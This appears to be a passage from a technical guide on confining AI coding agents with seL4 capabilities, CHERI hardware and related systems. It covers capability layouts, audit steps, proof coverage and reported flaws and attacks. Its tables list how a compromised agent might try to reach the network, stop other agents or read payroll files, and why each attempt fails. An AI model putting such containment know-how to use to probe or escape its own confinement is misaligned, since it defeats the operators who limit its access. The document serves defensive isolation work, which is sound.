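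The kernel never interprets the subject or the text, so the mail server has to treat both as hostile input. A text too long to fit in a message would have to go through a page of memory that both programs can access. In that case the server should copy the text before checking it, because another of the agent's threads could change it after the check but before the server sends it. Endpoints are meant for calling functions in another address space, and *How to and how not to use seL4 IPC* (microkerneldude, 2019), a post on Heiser's blog, advises against using them for anything else.

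The badge is a number of up to 64 bits, which the launcher chooses when it mints the capability. The kernel delivers it with each message, and the agent can't remove or change it. According to the seL4 Foundation's tutorial on message passing, the badge delivered is that of the capability the sender invoked. The server can therefore tell which permission the caller used, but not which program made the call. For example, agent A and its helper both appear as 17. Before reusing a badge number, the launcher should cancel any messages still queued under it, for which seL4 has a separate operation. Otherwise, the server could apply the new agent's permissions to the old agent's request.

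### The capability space of a small agent

For example, an agent might be allowed to read the project file store and send one message to the company's accountant. Its CNode would have 16 slots, 14 of them empty.

| Slot | Capability | Rights | Badge | Server's record for the badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty, by convention | – | – | – |
| 1 | file server's endpoint | Write, GrantReply | 41 | project files, read only |
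| 2 | mail server's endpoint | Write, GrantReply | 17 | accountant, one message, no attachments |
| 3–15 | empty | – | – | – |

The agent needs the Write permission shown in the rights column even to read files, because it has to send a request to the file server's endpoint. The "read only" rule is in the file server's record, and the kernel has no information about it.

The launcher holds the capabilities to the agent's thread, CNode, frames and untyped memory. The agent can run without them, since the kernel already has the thread's CNode and address space on record. A compromised agent that tried to get more access would fare as follows:

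| The agent tries to | Result |
|---|---|
| invoke slot 5 | the kernel finds an empty slot and returns an error |
| invoke address 70,000 | the guard doesn't match, and the lookup fails |
| open a network connection | it has no capability to the network server or the network card |
| stop agent B | it has no capability to B's thread |
| create a thread or obtain more memory | it has no untyped memory |
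| give its mail permission to agent B | it has no CNode capability and no Grant right |
| read the payroll files | the kernel delivers the request, and the file server refuses it |
| overwrite a project file | the kernel delivers the request, and the file server refuses it |

In the last two rows, the protection depends entirely on the file server. An operator who wanted the kernel to keep payroll separate could run a second file server for the payroll data and give the agent no endpoint to it. The server for the project files would then need no capability to the payroll data.

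This agent can't run shell commands, which account for most of a coding agent's tool calls. Starting a process requires memory, a thread and a capability space, so the agent would need a third endpoint, to a server that creates processes on its behalf. That server would have to give each new process no more access than the agent has.

### What seL4 leaves to other software

seL4 separates address spaces but not the parts of a program within one. If the agent's image parser has a memory bug, an attacker who exploits it can use slots 1 and 2 just as the agent can. seL4 does allow each thread its own capability space, but this doesn't help much when threads share memory. A hijacked parser thread could overwrite another thread's data and cause that thread to make the call. The operator would have to move the parser into its own process and give it only the image and somewhere to put the result.

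Somebody also has to write or adapt the servers for files, networking and devices. Heiser calls seL4 the assembly language of operating systems and concedes that most of its successful deployments so far have involved its creators or several graduates of their university. LionsOS, a newer system built on seL4, reduces the work. Heiser reports that a second-year student wrote its driver for one Ethernet controller in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. But LionsOS is for embedded devices, and its set of components is fixed before the machine starts.

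Drivers need particular care because many devices can read and write memory directly, bypassing the processor's page tables. A hostile driver could have a device overwrite another program's memory. To prevent this, the operator needs an IOMMU, a circuit that restricts which memory each device can reach, and has to configure it correctly.

Compilers, package managers and most other tools that coding agents use are written to run on Linux. The practical way to keep these tools on seL4 is to run Linux in a virtual machine. Inside that machine, every program again has its user's ambient authority, so agents that must not trust one another need separate machines. seL4 then limits what each machine can reach. In a project for the US defence research agency DARPA, engineers moved the software of a Boeing unmanned helicopter onto seL4, leaving the camera software in a Linux virtual machine. According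 to Heiser, professional penetration testers had easily broken into the original system. In the final version, they could take over the Linux machine but couldn't get out of it. This is good evidence that seL4 can confine a virtual machine, though only in a system whose components didn't change while it ran.

Virtual machines can also expose kernel bugs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists a fix for a flaw on 64-bit x86 that could give an attacker control of the kernel. The attacker would first need control of both the guest and the program that manages its virtual machine. The flaw affected a configuration that seL4's correctness proofs don't cover.

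### Common mistakes and how to find them

The seL4 Foundation's tutorial *Capabilities* explains that a root task begins with capabilities to everything the kernel controls. If the root task also launches agents and reads their manifests, one parsing bug exposes the whole machine. It is safer for the root task to divide the memory and devices among smaller managers and then do as little as possible. Heiser describes this arrangement, in which each manager controls its own share and cannot interfere with the others.

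Shared servers tend to accumulate authority in the same way. A file server with access to every store is convenient, but its clients then depend on its code to keep the stores separate, just as Tymshare depended on its compiler.

Agents can also receive too much authority. An untyped capability would let an agent manage its own memory, but would give a compromised agent more of the kernel to attack. seL4 version 16.0.0 fixed a bug on 32-bit Arm that let any component with untyped memory crash the system, even in configurations with proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes another crash, on x86 machines with virtualisation enabled, that any thread with an untyped capability and a CNode capability could trigger. An agent with only the two endpoints above could not have caused either crash.

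An audit starts from a list of who holds what. seL4 has a formal language for such lists, CapDL, and the Microkit framework generates a CapDL description of each system it builds. (The proofs that a running Microkit system matches its description are incomplete.) The seL4 Foundation's *July 2026 Releases of seL4, Microkit, CAmkES, capDL, and Rust support* (2026) includes tools that generate, parse and load these descriptions. With one in hand, an auditor can check the following:

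- **Memory and control:** which programs other than the launcher and managers hold untyped memory, CNodes or other programs' threads. Agents should hold none.
- **Receiving:** which programs have Read on each endpoint. Only the server should, because anyone else with this right can intercept other agents' requests and answer them.
- **Badges:** which clients hold an endpoint capability without a badge. A client that also has a CNode capability can mint any badge it likes from it, and so pass as another agent.
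- **Passing on:** which agents have Grant on an endpoint that leads to another agent. They can hand over their permissions.
- **Shared memory:** which frames appear in two address spaces. If one program can write to a frame and the other can read it, data can flow between them without any call.

The auditor should then trace the indirect routes. An agent with no network capability may still be able to call a package installer that has one. Whether the agent can reach the network this way depends on what the installer accepts, which the CapDL description doesn't cover. The description also doesn't distinguish read-only from read-write access to a file store, because those capabilities differ only in their badge numbers. The auditor should therefore check the servers' own records too.

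A boot-time description of how capabilities are distributed soon goes out of date on a machine that keeps loading agents. Debug builds of seL4 can print the current distribution, so an operator can load and remove agents on a test machine and compare the printouts. In production, the launcher should log every capability it hands out.

### Capsicum, Zircon and WebAssembly

Three other systems enforce similar rules in software and may be easier to adopt.

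| System | What enforces it | How to withdraw a permission | Agent tools it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsicum | the FreeBSD kernel | end the process, or have a server in between refuse requests | parsers and converters with known inputs |
| Zircon | the Zircon kernel | close the server's end of the channel, or end the process | separate services that come and go |
| WebAssembly | a runtime in an ordinary process | have the host's function refuse, or discard the module | small tools and generated code |

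Capsicum adds a capability mode to FreeBSD. A process in this mode cannot open files by absolute path or connect to a network address of its choice, and neither it nor its children can leave the mode. It keeps the file descriptors it already holds, and its creator can restrict each one to certain operations, such as reading. If it holds a descriptor for a directory, it can also open the files inside. A launcher can therefore confine a PDF converter by giving it one input descriptor and one output descriptor. Compilers and shell scripts are harder to confine because they open many files by name. CheriBSD inherits Capsicum from FreeBSD, so an operator who chooses the hardware design can use Capsicum to restrict access to files, but the whole FreeBSD kernel remains in the trusted computing base.

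Zircon, the kernel of Google's Fuchsia operating system, is the closest of the three to seL4. File systems, network code and most drivers run as user-level programs. A program refers to kernel objects through handles, each with its own rights, and the kernel checks those rights at each call. A program can duplicate a handle with the same or fewer rights, if the handle allows duplication, and can send it to another program through a channel. Zircon keeps no derivation tree, so a launcher can't revoke every copy of a handle in one operation. Fuchsia can start new components while it runs, which suits a changing set of agents better than a fixed Microkit system does. But its kernel has no correctness proof comparable to seL4's, and Linux tools need porting or a compatibility layer.

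WebAssembly is an instruction format for programs that run inside a host program. A module has no instruction for making system calls and can affect the outside world only through the functions that the host supplies when it loads the module. A host can therefore recreate the example above by supplying one function that reads a particular file store and another that calls a particular tool server. The runtime also lets a module access only the memory that the host has given it, so modules from different agents can safely share an address space, which they couldn't do under seL4 alone. WebAssembly suits generated code whose language compiles to it, but not existing native programs or most package installers.

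The runtime, which includes a compiler, is large, and a bug in it can let a module escape with all the host process's permissions. Running the host in an seL4 process or in Capsicum's capability mode limits the damage. The runtime also checks only that a memory access falls within the module's whole memory, not within the particular buffer, so an overrun in a C parser can still corrupt the module's other data.

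## How a processor enforces capabilities in hardware

On a CHERI processor, each pointer carries the limits of its own buffer, so the processor catches a buffer overrun at the instruction that causes it. Neither seL4 nor a WebAssembly runtime can do this within one program's memory.

### The fields of a capability

On a 64-bit processor, an ordinary pointer is a 64-bit address. A CHERI capability is twice as long. Half of it is an address, and the other half describes what the holder may do with that address. The processor also keeps a one-bit tag outside these 128 bits.

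| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Address | where the pointer currently points | 8,000 |
| Bounds | the lowest address the holder may use, and the first address past the end | 8,000 and 9,000 |
| Permissions | whether the holder may load data, store data, load or store capabilities, or run code | load and store data |
| Object type | whether the capability is sealed, and under which number | not sealed |
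| Tag | whether the capability is valid | valid |

*Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions* (Watson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) is the reference for the format. *Cheri ISA Semantic*, a set of notes on a 2022 draft of that reference, lists 16 bits for permissions, 18 for the object type and one for a flag. That leaves at most 29 bits for the two bounds, which would take 128 bits if written out in full.

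The compression works because a pointer nearly always lies inside or close to its object, so the leading digits of the address and of both bounds are mostly the same. The capability stores the remaining digits of the bounds much like a floating-point number, so small objects get exact bounds, while large ones must start and end on rounder addresses. An allocator therefore pads large blocks so that the rounded bounds of one don't overlap the next. The address can also move slightly outside the bounds, because real C programs move pointers out of bounds and back again before using them. If the address moves too far, the bounds can no longer be decoded correctly, and the processor invalidates the capability.

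Every 16 bytes of memory has one tag. Tags have no addresses, so a program can't write to them directly. Conventional memory chips have no place to store tags. Watson and colleagues describe a memory controller that keeps them in a reserved table taking up less than 1% of memory, and the caches carry each tag along with its data.

### Tracing a parser through the checks

Three rules make a capability unforgeable. Provenance means that a valid capability can come only from another valid capability, through an instruction meant for the purpose. Integrity means that if a program overwrites any part of a capability in memory with ordinary data, the processor clears its tag. Monotonicity means that a derived capability never has wider bounds or more permissions than its source. When the machine starts, the processor gives the firmware capabilities to all of memory. The firmware passes some of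 this access to the boot loader, which passes some to the operating system, and so on down to the application.

Suppose an agent's framework has put a downloaded image in 1,000 bytes of memory starting at address 8,000, and a parser should be allowed to read only the 64-byte header.

| Operation | Bounds and permissions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The framework narrows the bounds to the header | 8,000–8,064, load and store | allowed |
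| The framework removes the store permission | 8,000–8,064, load | allowed |
| The parser loads the byte at 8,063 | unchanged | loads the header's last byte |
| The parser loads the byte at 8,064 | unchanged | exception |
| The parser asks for bounds of 8,000–9,000 | none | exception, or a capability without a tag |
| The parser uses 16 bytes of the image as a pointer | none, because there is no tag | exception |

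The first two operations are legal because they only remove access. According to Moore (2024), the RISC-V instruction that changes permissions combines them with a mask using a bitwise AND, which can clear a permission but never set one.

For the out-of-bounds load, moving the address to 8,064 is harmless in itself and the capability keeps its tag, but the load fails. In the formal definition of a load that Watson and colleagues reproduce for an early CHERI processor, the processor checks that the tag is set, that the capability isn't sealed, that it has the load permission, and that the whole access lies within the bounds. The memory management unit translates the address only after these checks pass, so the kernel's page tables still apply. Here the bounds check fails, so the parser receives no data.

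The forged pointer fails sooner because copying an image file into memory as data doesn't set a tag, even if the file contains exactly the 128 bits of a capability to all of memory. The tag check also catches an attacker who changes a single byte of a genuine return address.

After an exception, the kernel sends the program a signal. CheriBSD uses its own signal, SIGPROT, while CHERI versions of Linux use SIGSEGV, the usual signal for a bad memory access (Metzger and Davis, 2026, *Portable CHERI OS APIs*). The signal normally ends the program.

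The processor enforces whatever bounds it is given, so software must choose them well. The memory allocator sets bounds for each block it hands out, the compiler for variables on the stack, and the kernel for memory it maps into the program. *Two Stories for "What is CHERI?"* (2023) points out that whoever writes an allocator has to narrow the bounds explicitly, because no compiler could infer them from the source code. A capability stays valid after the program frees the memory it refers to. CheriBSD can hold freed memory back from reuse until it has swept the program's memory for leftover capabilities, a task closely related to removing an agent.

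### Calling another compartment without entering the kernel

A compartment is an isolated part of a program that shares an address space with other parts. It can reach only the memory that its capabilities lead to, directly or through capabilities stored in that memory. Monotonicity keeps it within that memory, but a compartment that can never gain access also can't call code that needs more access than it has.

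Software can copy a sealed capability and pass it around, but can't change it or use it to access memory until the processor unseals it. The right to seal or unseal capabilities with a given object type is itself a capability.

Suppose a plugin needs documents signed but must not see the signing key:

1. Trusted set-up code makes a capability to the signer's entry point and another to the memory containing the key. It seals both under object type 7 and keeps the sealing capability to itself.
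2. The set-up code gives the sealed pair to the plugin. If the plugin tries to read the key or to move the entry point past the signer's checks, the processor refuses.
3. The plugin puts a capability to the document in a register and executes CCall, an instruction that takes the sealed pair.
4. The processor checks that the two object types match. This stops the plugin from combining the signer's code with another compartment's data.
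5. The processor unseals both capabilities and jumps to the entry point in one step. The signer's code now has access to the key, and the plugin's code is no longer running.
6. The signer writes the signature, clears any registers that hold its own capabilities, and returns through an entry point that the caller supplied.

In seL4, the equivalent call goes through the kernel, which finds the endpoint and copies the message. With CCall, the processor stays in user mode and doesn't copy the document. The signer still has to treat the request as hostile, just as a tool server does, because CCall controls where the signer starts and what memory it can reach but doesn't check whether it should sign this document.

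CHERI also has a simpler form, the sealed entry or sentry, which is a single code capability that a program can jump to but not alter. Support for the two forms differs between processors. *Bringing memory safety to BSD with CHERI* (Davis, 2026) explains that Arm's prototype CHERI processor, Morello, included several ways of switching compartments so that researchers could compare them, whereas the RISC-V version has only a minimal set. The CHERI specification for RISC-V lists its general sealing instructions as experimental, so an operator who plans to use sealed pairs should check that the processor supports them.

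### Pure-capability code and CHERI hybrid mode

These protections cover only the pointers that the compiler turned into capabilities. In pure-capability code, the compiler does this for every pointer, including those the programmer never sees, such as return addresses and the stack pointer. In CHERI hybrid mode, pointers are plain addresses unless the programmer marks them as capabilities.

The processor checks even plain addresses against a capability, which is held in the default data capability register. In hybrid mode, this capability normally covers all the program's memory. In pure-capability code, the register is empty, so any attempt to use a plain address fails.

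| | Pure-capability code | CHERI hybrid mode |
|---|---|---|
| Overrun through an ordinary pointer | stopped at the object's bounds | allowed within the default data capability |
| Corrupted return address | stopped when used | usually not detected |
| Marked pointer | same protection as every other pointer | protected |
| Existing compiled programs | need recompiling | compatible |
| Main use | applications, and a kernel built this way | start-up code and links to older code |

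Anderson (2026) also describes hybrid mode as mostly a way to connect the two kinds of code. *Two Stories* argues for another use, which it calls speculative. A program can narrow the default data capability before it runs some older code, which then can't use plain addresses to reach anything outside that region. In the post's example, a program allocates two small buffers, narrows the default data capability to the first, and gets a SIGPROT when it reads the second. This is an easy way to isolate a library that nobody wants to port, although overruns within the region go undetected.

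A buyer therefore learns little about safety from the claim that a product runs on CHERI. CheriBSD runs ordinary 64-bit FreeBSD programs through a compatibility layer that doesn't give each of their pointers its own bounds. If an agent installs a package compiled for ordinary FreeBSD, that package runs without CHERI's memory protection even though the rest of the machine has it.

Davis reports that well-written C such as OpenSSH can often be recompiled without changes, while operating systems, language runtimes and browsers need significant work. Chromium, with over 40 million lines of code, took about 18 person-months to reach basic functionality. Coding agents depend heavily on language runtimes, so an operator should first check that pure-capability versions of those runtimes exist.

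### Library compartments in CheriBSD

CheriBSD is the main general-purpose system built for CHERI. Its kernel can be compiled in either mode, and a pure-capability program passes pointers to the kernel as capabilities.

It can also put each shared library in a compartment of its own. An agent that links to an image decoder, a compression library and a cryptography library would get a compartment for each, without changes to the source code. Gao and Watson (2023), in *Library-based Compartmentalisation on CHERI*, describe how this works. When a program starts, the dynamic linker connects each call in one library to the function it names in another. With compartments switched on, it connects the call to a trampoline instead, a short piece of trusted code that does the following:

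1. It saves the return address on a stack that only trusted code can reach.
2. It switches from the caller's stack to the other library's own stack.
3. It jumps to the requested function.
4. When the function returns, it restores the caller's stack and goes back to the saved address.

A hijacked image decoder can therefore call only the functions it was linked to, and it can't return to an address of its choice. It also has no capability to the cryptography library's keys unless something passes it one.

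Gao, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Efficient linkage-based compartmentalization on CHERI*, say that Chromium regularly runs with more than 500 compartments in one process, compared with at most 16 for a competing Intel mechanism. Of the thousands of C and C++ programs they tested, only the V8 JavaScript engine needed source changes for compartments, and those came to fewer than 300 lines. They used Morello and Codasip's X730, a commercial RISC-V core. So far these claims come from an abstract, and Cambridge expects to release the full report by 15 November 2026.

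CheriBSD's *compartmentalization* manual page calls the feature experimental and says that isolation between compartments is incomplete. For example, any compartment can access another compartment's thread-local variables, and a signal handler may see or change the state of the code it interrupted. The page assumes that an attacker can take over application code through an existing bug, but that the compiler tools and package manager can be trusted. The assumption of trust is a poor fit for agents that download extensions from strangers.

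Davis, one of CheriBSD's developers, considers CheriBSD's bounds protection highly robust but says some other features aren't suitable for industrial deployment. His project is moving the more mature parts into standard FreeBSD, aiming for version 16. He schedules work on library compartments for October 2026 to February 2027, followed by protection against reuse of freed memory by June 2027.

### Files, network access and processor time

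The processor checks access to memory, but a program opens files and network connections through system calls to the kernel. If a hijacked decoder can call `open`, it can open any file that the agent's process may open. The processor's checks don't prevent this, because every memory access involved is valid. CheriBSD's manual page lists `open` among the calls that give a compartment too much privilege. It advises denying a compartment access to most system calls and auditing every remaining use.

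Capsicum can restrict a process only as a whole, so its limits apply equally to every compartment inside. If the main program needs the network and the decoder doesn't, Capsicum alone can't give them different permissions. Gao and Watson therefore listed finer control of system calls and their arguments as one of the next steps for the design.

Processor time raises a similar problem. A call to a compartment works like an ordinary function call, so if the decoder loops forever, its caller waits forever. The kernel can interrupt the thread and let other programs run, but it doesn't divide the thread's time among compartments. A bounds violation in one library also normally ends the whole process, including any other agents running in it.

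On CheriBSD, it is therefore safer to give each agent its own process, with its own limits on files, memory and processor time, and to use compartments for the libraries inside each process. CheriBSD's developers are also working on processes that share one address space and are isolated from each other by capabilities. CheriBSD's *Userlevel software compartmentalization (experimental)* says that this feature exists only in a development branch, not in current releases.

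### A FreeBSD flaw found with a language model

In spring 2026, a flaw found with the help of a language model became a test of CHERI that its designers hadn't chosen. The flaw, CVE-2026-4747, was a stack buffer overflow in FreeBSD's kernel code for authenticating remote procedure calls. It let an attacker run code in the kernel over the network. CheriBSD contained the same authentication code.

*CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* (Davis, 2026) reports that a Cambridge researcher studied the public exploits and reproduced their first step, the overflow, on CheriBSD. The processor raised a bounds violation before the overflow could corrupt any memory, so an attacker could not have carried out the later steps. The kernel then stopped and the machine rebooted.

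Davis doesn't name the processor or say how the kernel was compiled. The kernel was presumably pure-capability, because a hybrid kernel uses plain addresses for ordinary stack buffers and would probably not have caught the overflow. An operator who wants the same result should check how both the kernel and the applications were compiled.

An attacker could still cause a denial of service, which Davis describes as a downgrade from critical to high severity. A reboot is better than an attacker in control of the kernel, but on the reference host it would interrupt all 100 agents, and the attacker could send the same request again after the restart. Davis suggests that compartments inside the kernel might one day limit the failure to the affected service, but this is still research.

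The result is good evidence that CHERI stops this class of bug, because nobody had planted the flaw for a demonstration. But it is only one case, reported by a CheriBSD developer.

### A malicious library on CheriBSD and Morello Linux

In *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*, Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues (2026) instead tested the compartments, using Morello boards. They assumed that an attacker already controls one unprivileged library, for example through a compromised supplier, and wants data belonging to the main program. The library could call common system functions. They excluded processor flaws and attacks through direct system calls.

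Researchers found four weaknesses on Morello Linux, which relies more than CheriBSD on application programmers to set up isolation. Two remained on CheriBSD with library compartments and protection for freed memory switched on. In the final demonstration, a malicious library obtained a private key from the main program on CheriBSD.

In each attack, trusted software had either left a valid capability where the library could find it or handed over one that was too broad. No attack forged or widened a capability. Guzairov and colleagues therefore blame the operating systems, compilers and linkers rather than the architecture. That's fair for these four flaws, and CheriBSD's manual page already lists the linker problem as a known issue. But their work also shows a risk of putting compartments in one address space. A capability works for whoever holds it and may lead to memory containing more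 capabilities, so a single leak can give access to much of the program, whereas an address leaked from one ordinary process to another gives no such access.

| Problem | Where it lies | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries share a stack | Morello Linux | a separate stack for each compartment, as in CheriBSD |
| A library keeps access to memory it has freed | Morello Linux | withdrawing old capabilities, as CheriBSD does |
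| Reused memory still contains capabilities | both systems | clearing memory before reuse, at some cost in speed |
| The linker reveals capabilities meant for its own use | both systems | sealing what it returns |
| One leaked capability can lead to many others | the architecture | separate processes for code that must not share secrets |

An operator can expect updates to fix the first four problems, but the fifth will remain. A library from an unknown author should therefore run in its own process, even on a CHERI machine.

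### Bugs and misuse within valid bounds

CHERI does not stop a program from misusing memory it is allowed to access. If a tool server inserts an agent's text into a shell command, an attacker can add a second command without going outside any buffer. If a server compares the wrong user's name before releasing a document, every load and store in the comparison is legal. A misled agent that mails out a document it is allowed to read also passes every check, as it does under seL4.

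Calls between compartments are prone to the same kinds of mistake. A cryptography library that will sign anything is no safer in a compartment. CheriBSD's *Library compartmentalization* tutorial says that programmers must themselves harden the interfaces between libraries. Gao and Watson also saw no clear way to prevent corruption of a buffer shared by two compartments, other than relatively high-overhead methods such as passing messages or relying on the memory management unit.

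*Two Stories* is sceptical of elaborate arrangements of capabilities for a related reason. It predicts that programmers will give parts of a program more access than they need, because people are bad at reasoning about what a program will hold at each moment as it runs. Automatic bounds on ordinary C pointers largely avoid this problem, and they are also the part of CHERI with the best evidence.

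The value of hardware capabilities depends on the language the agents' tools are written in. Python and safe Rust already prevent buffer overruns, so CHERI adds little protection to a script that an agent writes in Python. It does protect the Python interpreter, which is usually written in C, and the native libraries that the script loads. A malicious script can delete the project's files without exploiting a memory bug, so the kernel has to stop it.

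## Counting what must be trusted

The kernel can stop a malicious script only if the kernel, the processor, the firmware that started the machine and the server that holds the files all work correctly. These components belong to the trusted computing base. Vendors often give its size as a single number, usually the kernel's lines of code. That number doesn't help a buyer much, because it leaves out most of the components and doesn't show which have been proved correct.

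### A counting procedure

The trusted computing base depends on which security property the system must enforce, so we have to choose a property before counting what must be trusted. The example here is that agent A cannot read agent B's data.

1. State the property precisely. "B's data" means B's memory, its project files and the requests it has sent to tool servers. Decide now whether learning something from timing counts as reading.
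2. Follow the data. Write down every place it rests or passes through, such as B's memory, the processor's registers while B runs, the file server, the disk and the memory of any accelerator.
3. List every component that can read one of those places or decide who may read it. Include components that finish their work before B starts, such as the firmware and the compiler that built the kernel.
4. Take the components one at a time. Suppose that an attacker controls this one and everything already crossed off. If A still can't read B's data, cross it off too.
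5. For each component left, record its size, the evidence that it is correct, the configuration which that evidence covers, and how much of B's data it could expose.
6. Repeat the count whenever the machine gains a driver, a tool server or a new kind of agent.

The words "and everything already crossed off" prevent the mistake of testing each component alone. For example, an IOMMU limits the memory that a network driver's device can access. No harm results if only the driver is malicious or only the IOMMU is broken, so someone who tested each alone would cross off both. But a malicious driver can do harm if the IOMMU is also broken, so once the driver is off the list, the IOMMU has to stay on it.

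Good design can remove large components from the list of what must be trusted. In an example from Heiser, a Linux virtual machine runs the network drivers, and other programs can reach it only through a small encryption component. A compromised Linux can then drop or delay B's traffic but can't read it. Keeping that traffic private therefore requires trusting the encryption component, but not the millions of lines of code in Linux. Linux would still have to be trusted if the goal were to stop A from cutting off B's network access.

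### What seL4's proofs establish

seL4's developers wrote a specification of the kernel in higher-order logic, a mathematical language that the proof-checking program Isabelle/HOL can process. The specification defines what each system call may do. The functional correctness proof shows that every behaviour of the C code is one that the specification allows. Buffer overruns and null-pointer errors in the kernel are therefore impossible, because the specification allows none.

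The specification itself could still be a bad one. If it allowed revocation to leave one copy of a capability behind, correct C code could leave one behind. seL4's developers therefore proved three security properties of the specification, which carry over to the code:

- **Integrity:** a program can't change data without write access to it.
- **Confidentiality:** a program can't read data, or infer it by other means, without read access.
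- **Availability:** a program can't prevent another from using resources it is entitled to.

A further proof checks the machine code that GCC produces from seL4's C code. GCC has hundreds of thousands of lines, and a bug or planted back door in it could compromise a kernel whose source code is correct. An automatic tool chain translates the C code and the machine code into a common form, divides both into small pieces and uses solvers to check that matching pieces do the same thing. If all the pieces match, GCC no longer has to be trusted for the kernel. It still has to be trusted for the tool servers, which don't go through this check.

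According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, the confidentiality theorem holds between the security domains of seL4's domain scheduler, not between arbitrary threads. A domain is a group of threads with its own fixed turns on the processor. For the theorem to cover every pair of agents, an operator would have to give each agent its own domain, and mostly idle agents would waste most of their turns. If A and B share a domain, the kernel still blocks any access that A's capabilities don't permit, but the theorem doesn't rule out subtler leaks between them.

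### Which processors the proofs cover

The proofs apply to particular builds of the kernel, which the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists. More recent announcements supersede some of its entries, so the table combines both sources as of autumn 2026.

| Build | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
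| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | yes | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | yes | yes | yes | not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes, except the fast path | yes | yes | sources differ |
| 64-bit x86 | yes, without the fast path | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| Any of these on several cores | no | no | no | no |

The fast path is a shortened route through the kernel for the most common messages. The seL4 Foundation's list of proofs has no separate entries for availability. The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm is new. According to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, the company Proofcraft finished it after the integrity proof, completing the isolation proofs for that architecture. *The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4, reports a proof for the machine code on 64-bit RISC-V, but the Foundation's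 list shows one only for 32-bit Arm. An operator who wants to avoid trusting the compiler on RISC-V should ask which release the proof covers.

Most servers have x86 processors. The verified x86 build has a proof of functional correctness but no security proofs, and it can't host virtual machines. The 64-bit Arm build is the only one with both hypervisor mode and the security proofs, so it suits a host that runs agents' tools in Linux virtual machines. Its platform is Nvidia's Jetson TX2, which is an embedded board rather than a server.

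The limit in the last row of the table is the most serious. In *AgentCgroup*, an agent used 8–13% of a core on average, so the reference host's 100 agents would need 8 to 13 cores even without bursts. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describes two ways to extend the proofs to multicore machines. UNSW Sydney favours a separate kernel on each core, and its researchers are working on the verification. Riverside Research has a prototype that runs one kernel on one core and forwards system calls from the others. For now, running 100 busy agents requires either a multicore seL4 without proofs or about ten single-core machines.

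An operator may also want to limit each agent's processor time, which requires MCS, a variant of the kernel. Heiser wrote in March 2026 that its verification should finish in 2027. In July, the seL4 Foundation announced a proof of functional correctness for MCS on 64-bit RISC-V, with work on 64-bit Arm continuing. The security proofs don't yet cover MCS, so an operator has to choose between the strongest proofs and strict time limits.

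### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that the processor follows its specification, that the boot code leaves the machine in the expected state, and that a small amount of assembly code is correct. None of the verified builds covers the IOMMU, the debugging interfaces or the boot process. The theorem prover could also be wrong, but this is the smallest concern, because Isabelle's core, which checks every proof, is a few tens of thousands of lines of code, and other researchers have used it for many unrelated proofs.

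These assumptions sometimes fail. The 32-bit Arm crash mentioned earlier affected verified builds because the proofs take the processor's cache operations for granted, and the kernel could perform one on memory that was no longer mapped. The seL4 Foundation fixed another such bug in the same release. With the right timing, one guest operating system could overwrite a register value that another was about to read. The proofs also assume that the kernel saves and restores such registers correctly.

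Of the assumptions behind seL4's proofs, the operator controls the configuration. The integrity theorem requires that isolated programs have no write access to each other, so it no longer covers programs A and B if a launcher maps a writable page into both. seL4's verified initialiser sets up the capabilities from a CapDL description at boot, but its verification doesn't cover what a launcher does later. On a host that keeps loading agents, the launcher must therefore be counted among the trusted components.

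The kernel's proofs also leave a gap between the kernel and the programs above it. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, claims that seL4 "has not been proved functionally correct enough to verify its users". Proving a tool server correct requires knowing what a system call guarantees to the program that makes it, and the existing proofs don't provide this in a usable form. When engineers at Galois verified an Ethernet driver for a system based on seL4, they had to replace the system calls with stand-ins that had minimal specifications. A proof about a tool server therefore still rests on an unproved link to the kernel, although this doesn't make the kernel itself less trustworthy.

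### Proofs about CHERI cover the architecture

On a CHERI machine, the processor does some of the work that a kernel would otherwise do, so it needs similar scrutiny. The main formal work concerns the instruction set architecture, which defines what each instruction does. Researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere translated complete CHERI instruction sets into mathematics, including Arm's for Morello, and proved that monotonicity holds for sequences of instructions as well as single ones. This means that code can't obtain a capability to more than it could already reach until it hands control to other code through an exception or a sealed capability.

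This rules out a flaw in the design, such as two harmless instructions that together widen a capability, but not a chip that departs from the design. Heiser makes the same point about ordinary processors: seL4's machine-code proof uses formal definitions of the Arm and RISC-V instruction sets, but nothing guarantees that a given chip follows them.

The architectural proof also takes the starting capabilities as given, so it doesn't rule out attacks like those on CheriBSD described earlier, which relied on capabilities that were too broad or left accessible. seL4's security theorems likewise hold only if the capabilities were distributed properly, so neither set of proofs can show that an agent received the right permissions.

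### CheriOS and CHERIoT RTOS

CheriBSD keeps a conventional kernel that can read everything. Two other systems use CHERI to reduce the amount of privileged software and limit what it can reach.

In CheriOS (Esswood, 2021), programs treat the operating system as malicious and trust only the CHERI processor and a small layer called the nanokernel. Normally a program has to trust whatever allocates its memory, because the allocator could keep access to it. CheriOS provides reservations, which let a program take private memory from an allocator it doesn't trust. It also provides foundations, which give a program a key based on a signature of its initial code and data, so that others can check which program it is. Together, reservations and foundations let a program send data through a network stack that can't read it, to a receiver that has shown it is a particular encryption library.

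For the example property, this removes the memory manager and the network stack from the list. The processor and the nanokernel remain on it, and a bug in either could still expose everything. CheriOS is a research prototype that Esswood tested on a small experimental processor, so it is more useful to a buyer as a design to learn from than as a product.

CHERIoT RTOS is for small embedded devices with tens to hundreds of kilobytes of memory. Its processor has no memory management unit, so only CHERI keeps programs apart. In *CHERIoT RTOS*, Amar, Chen and colleagues (2025) divide the trusted software into four parts and specify what an attacker could do with each.

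| Part | Job | What an attacker who controls it can do | On the list for this property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loader | creates the initial capabilities at boot | anything | yes |
| Switcher | changes between threads and compartments | read threads' registers and stacks | yes |
| Allocator | manages the shared heap | read or alter heap data | yes, if B keeps data there |
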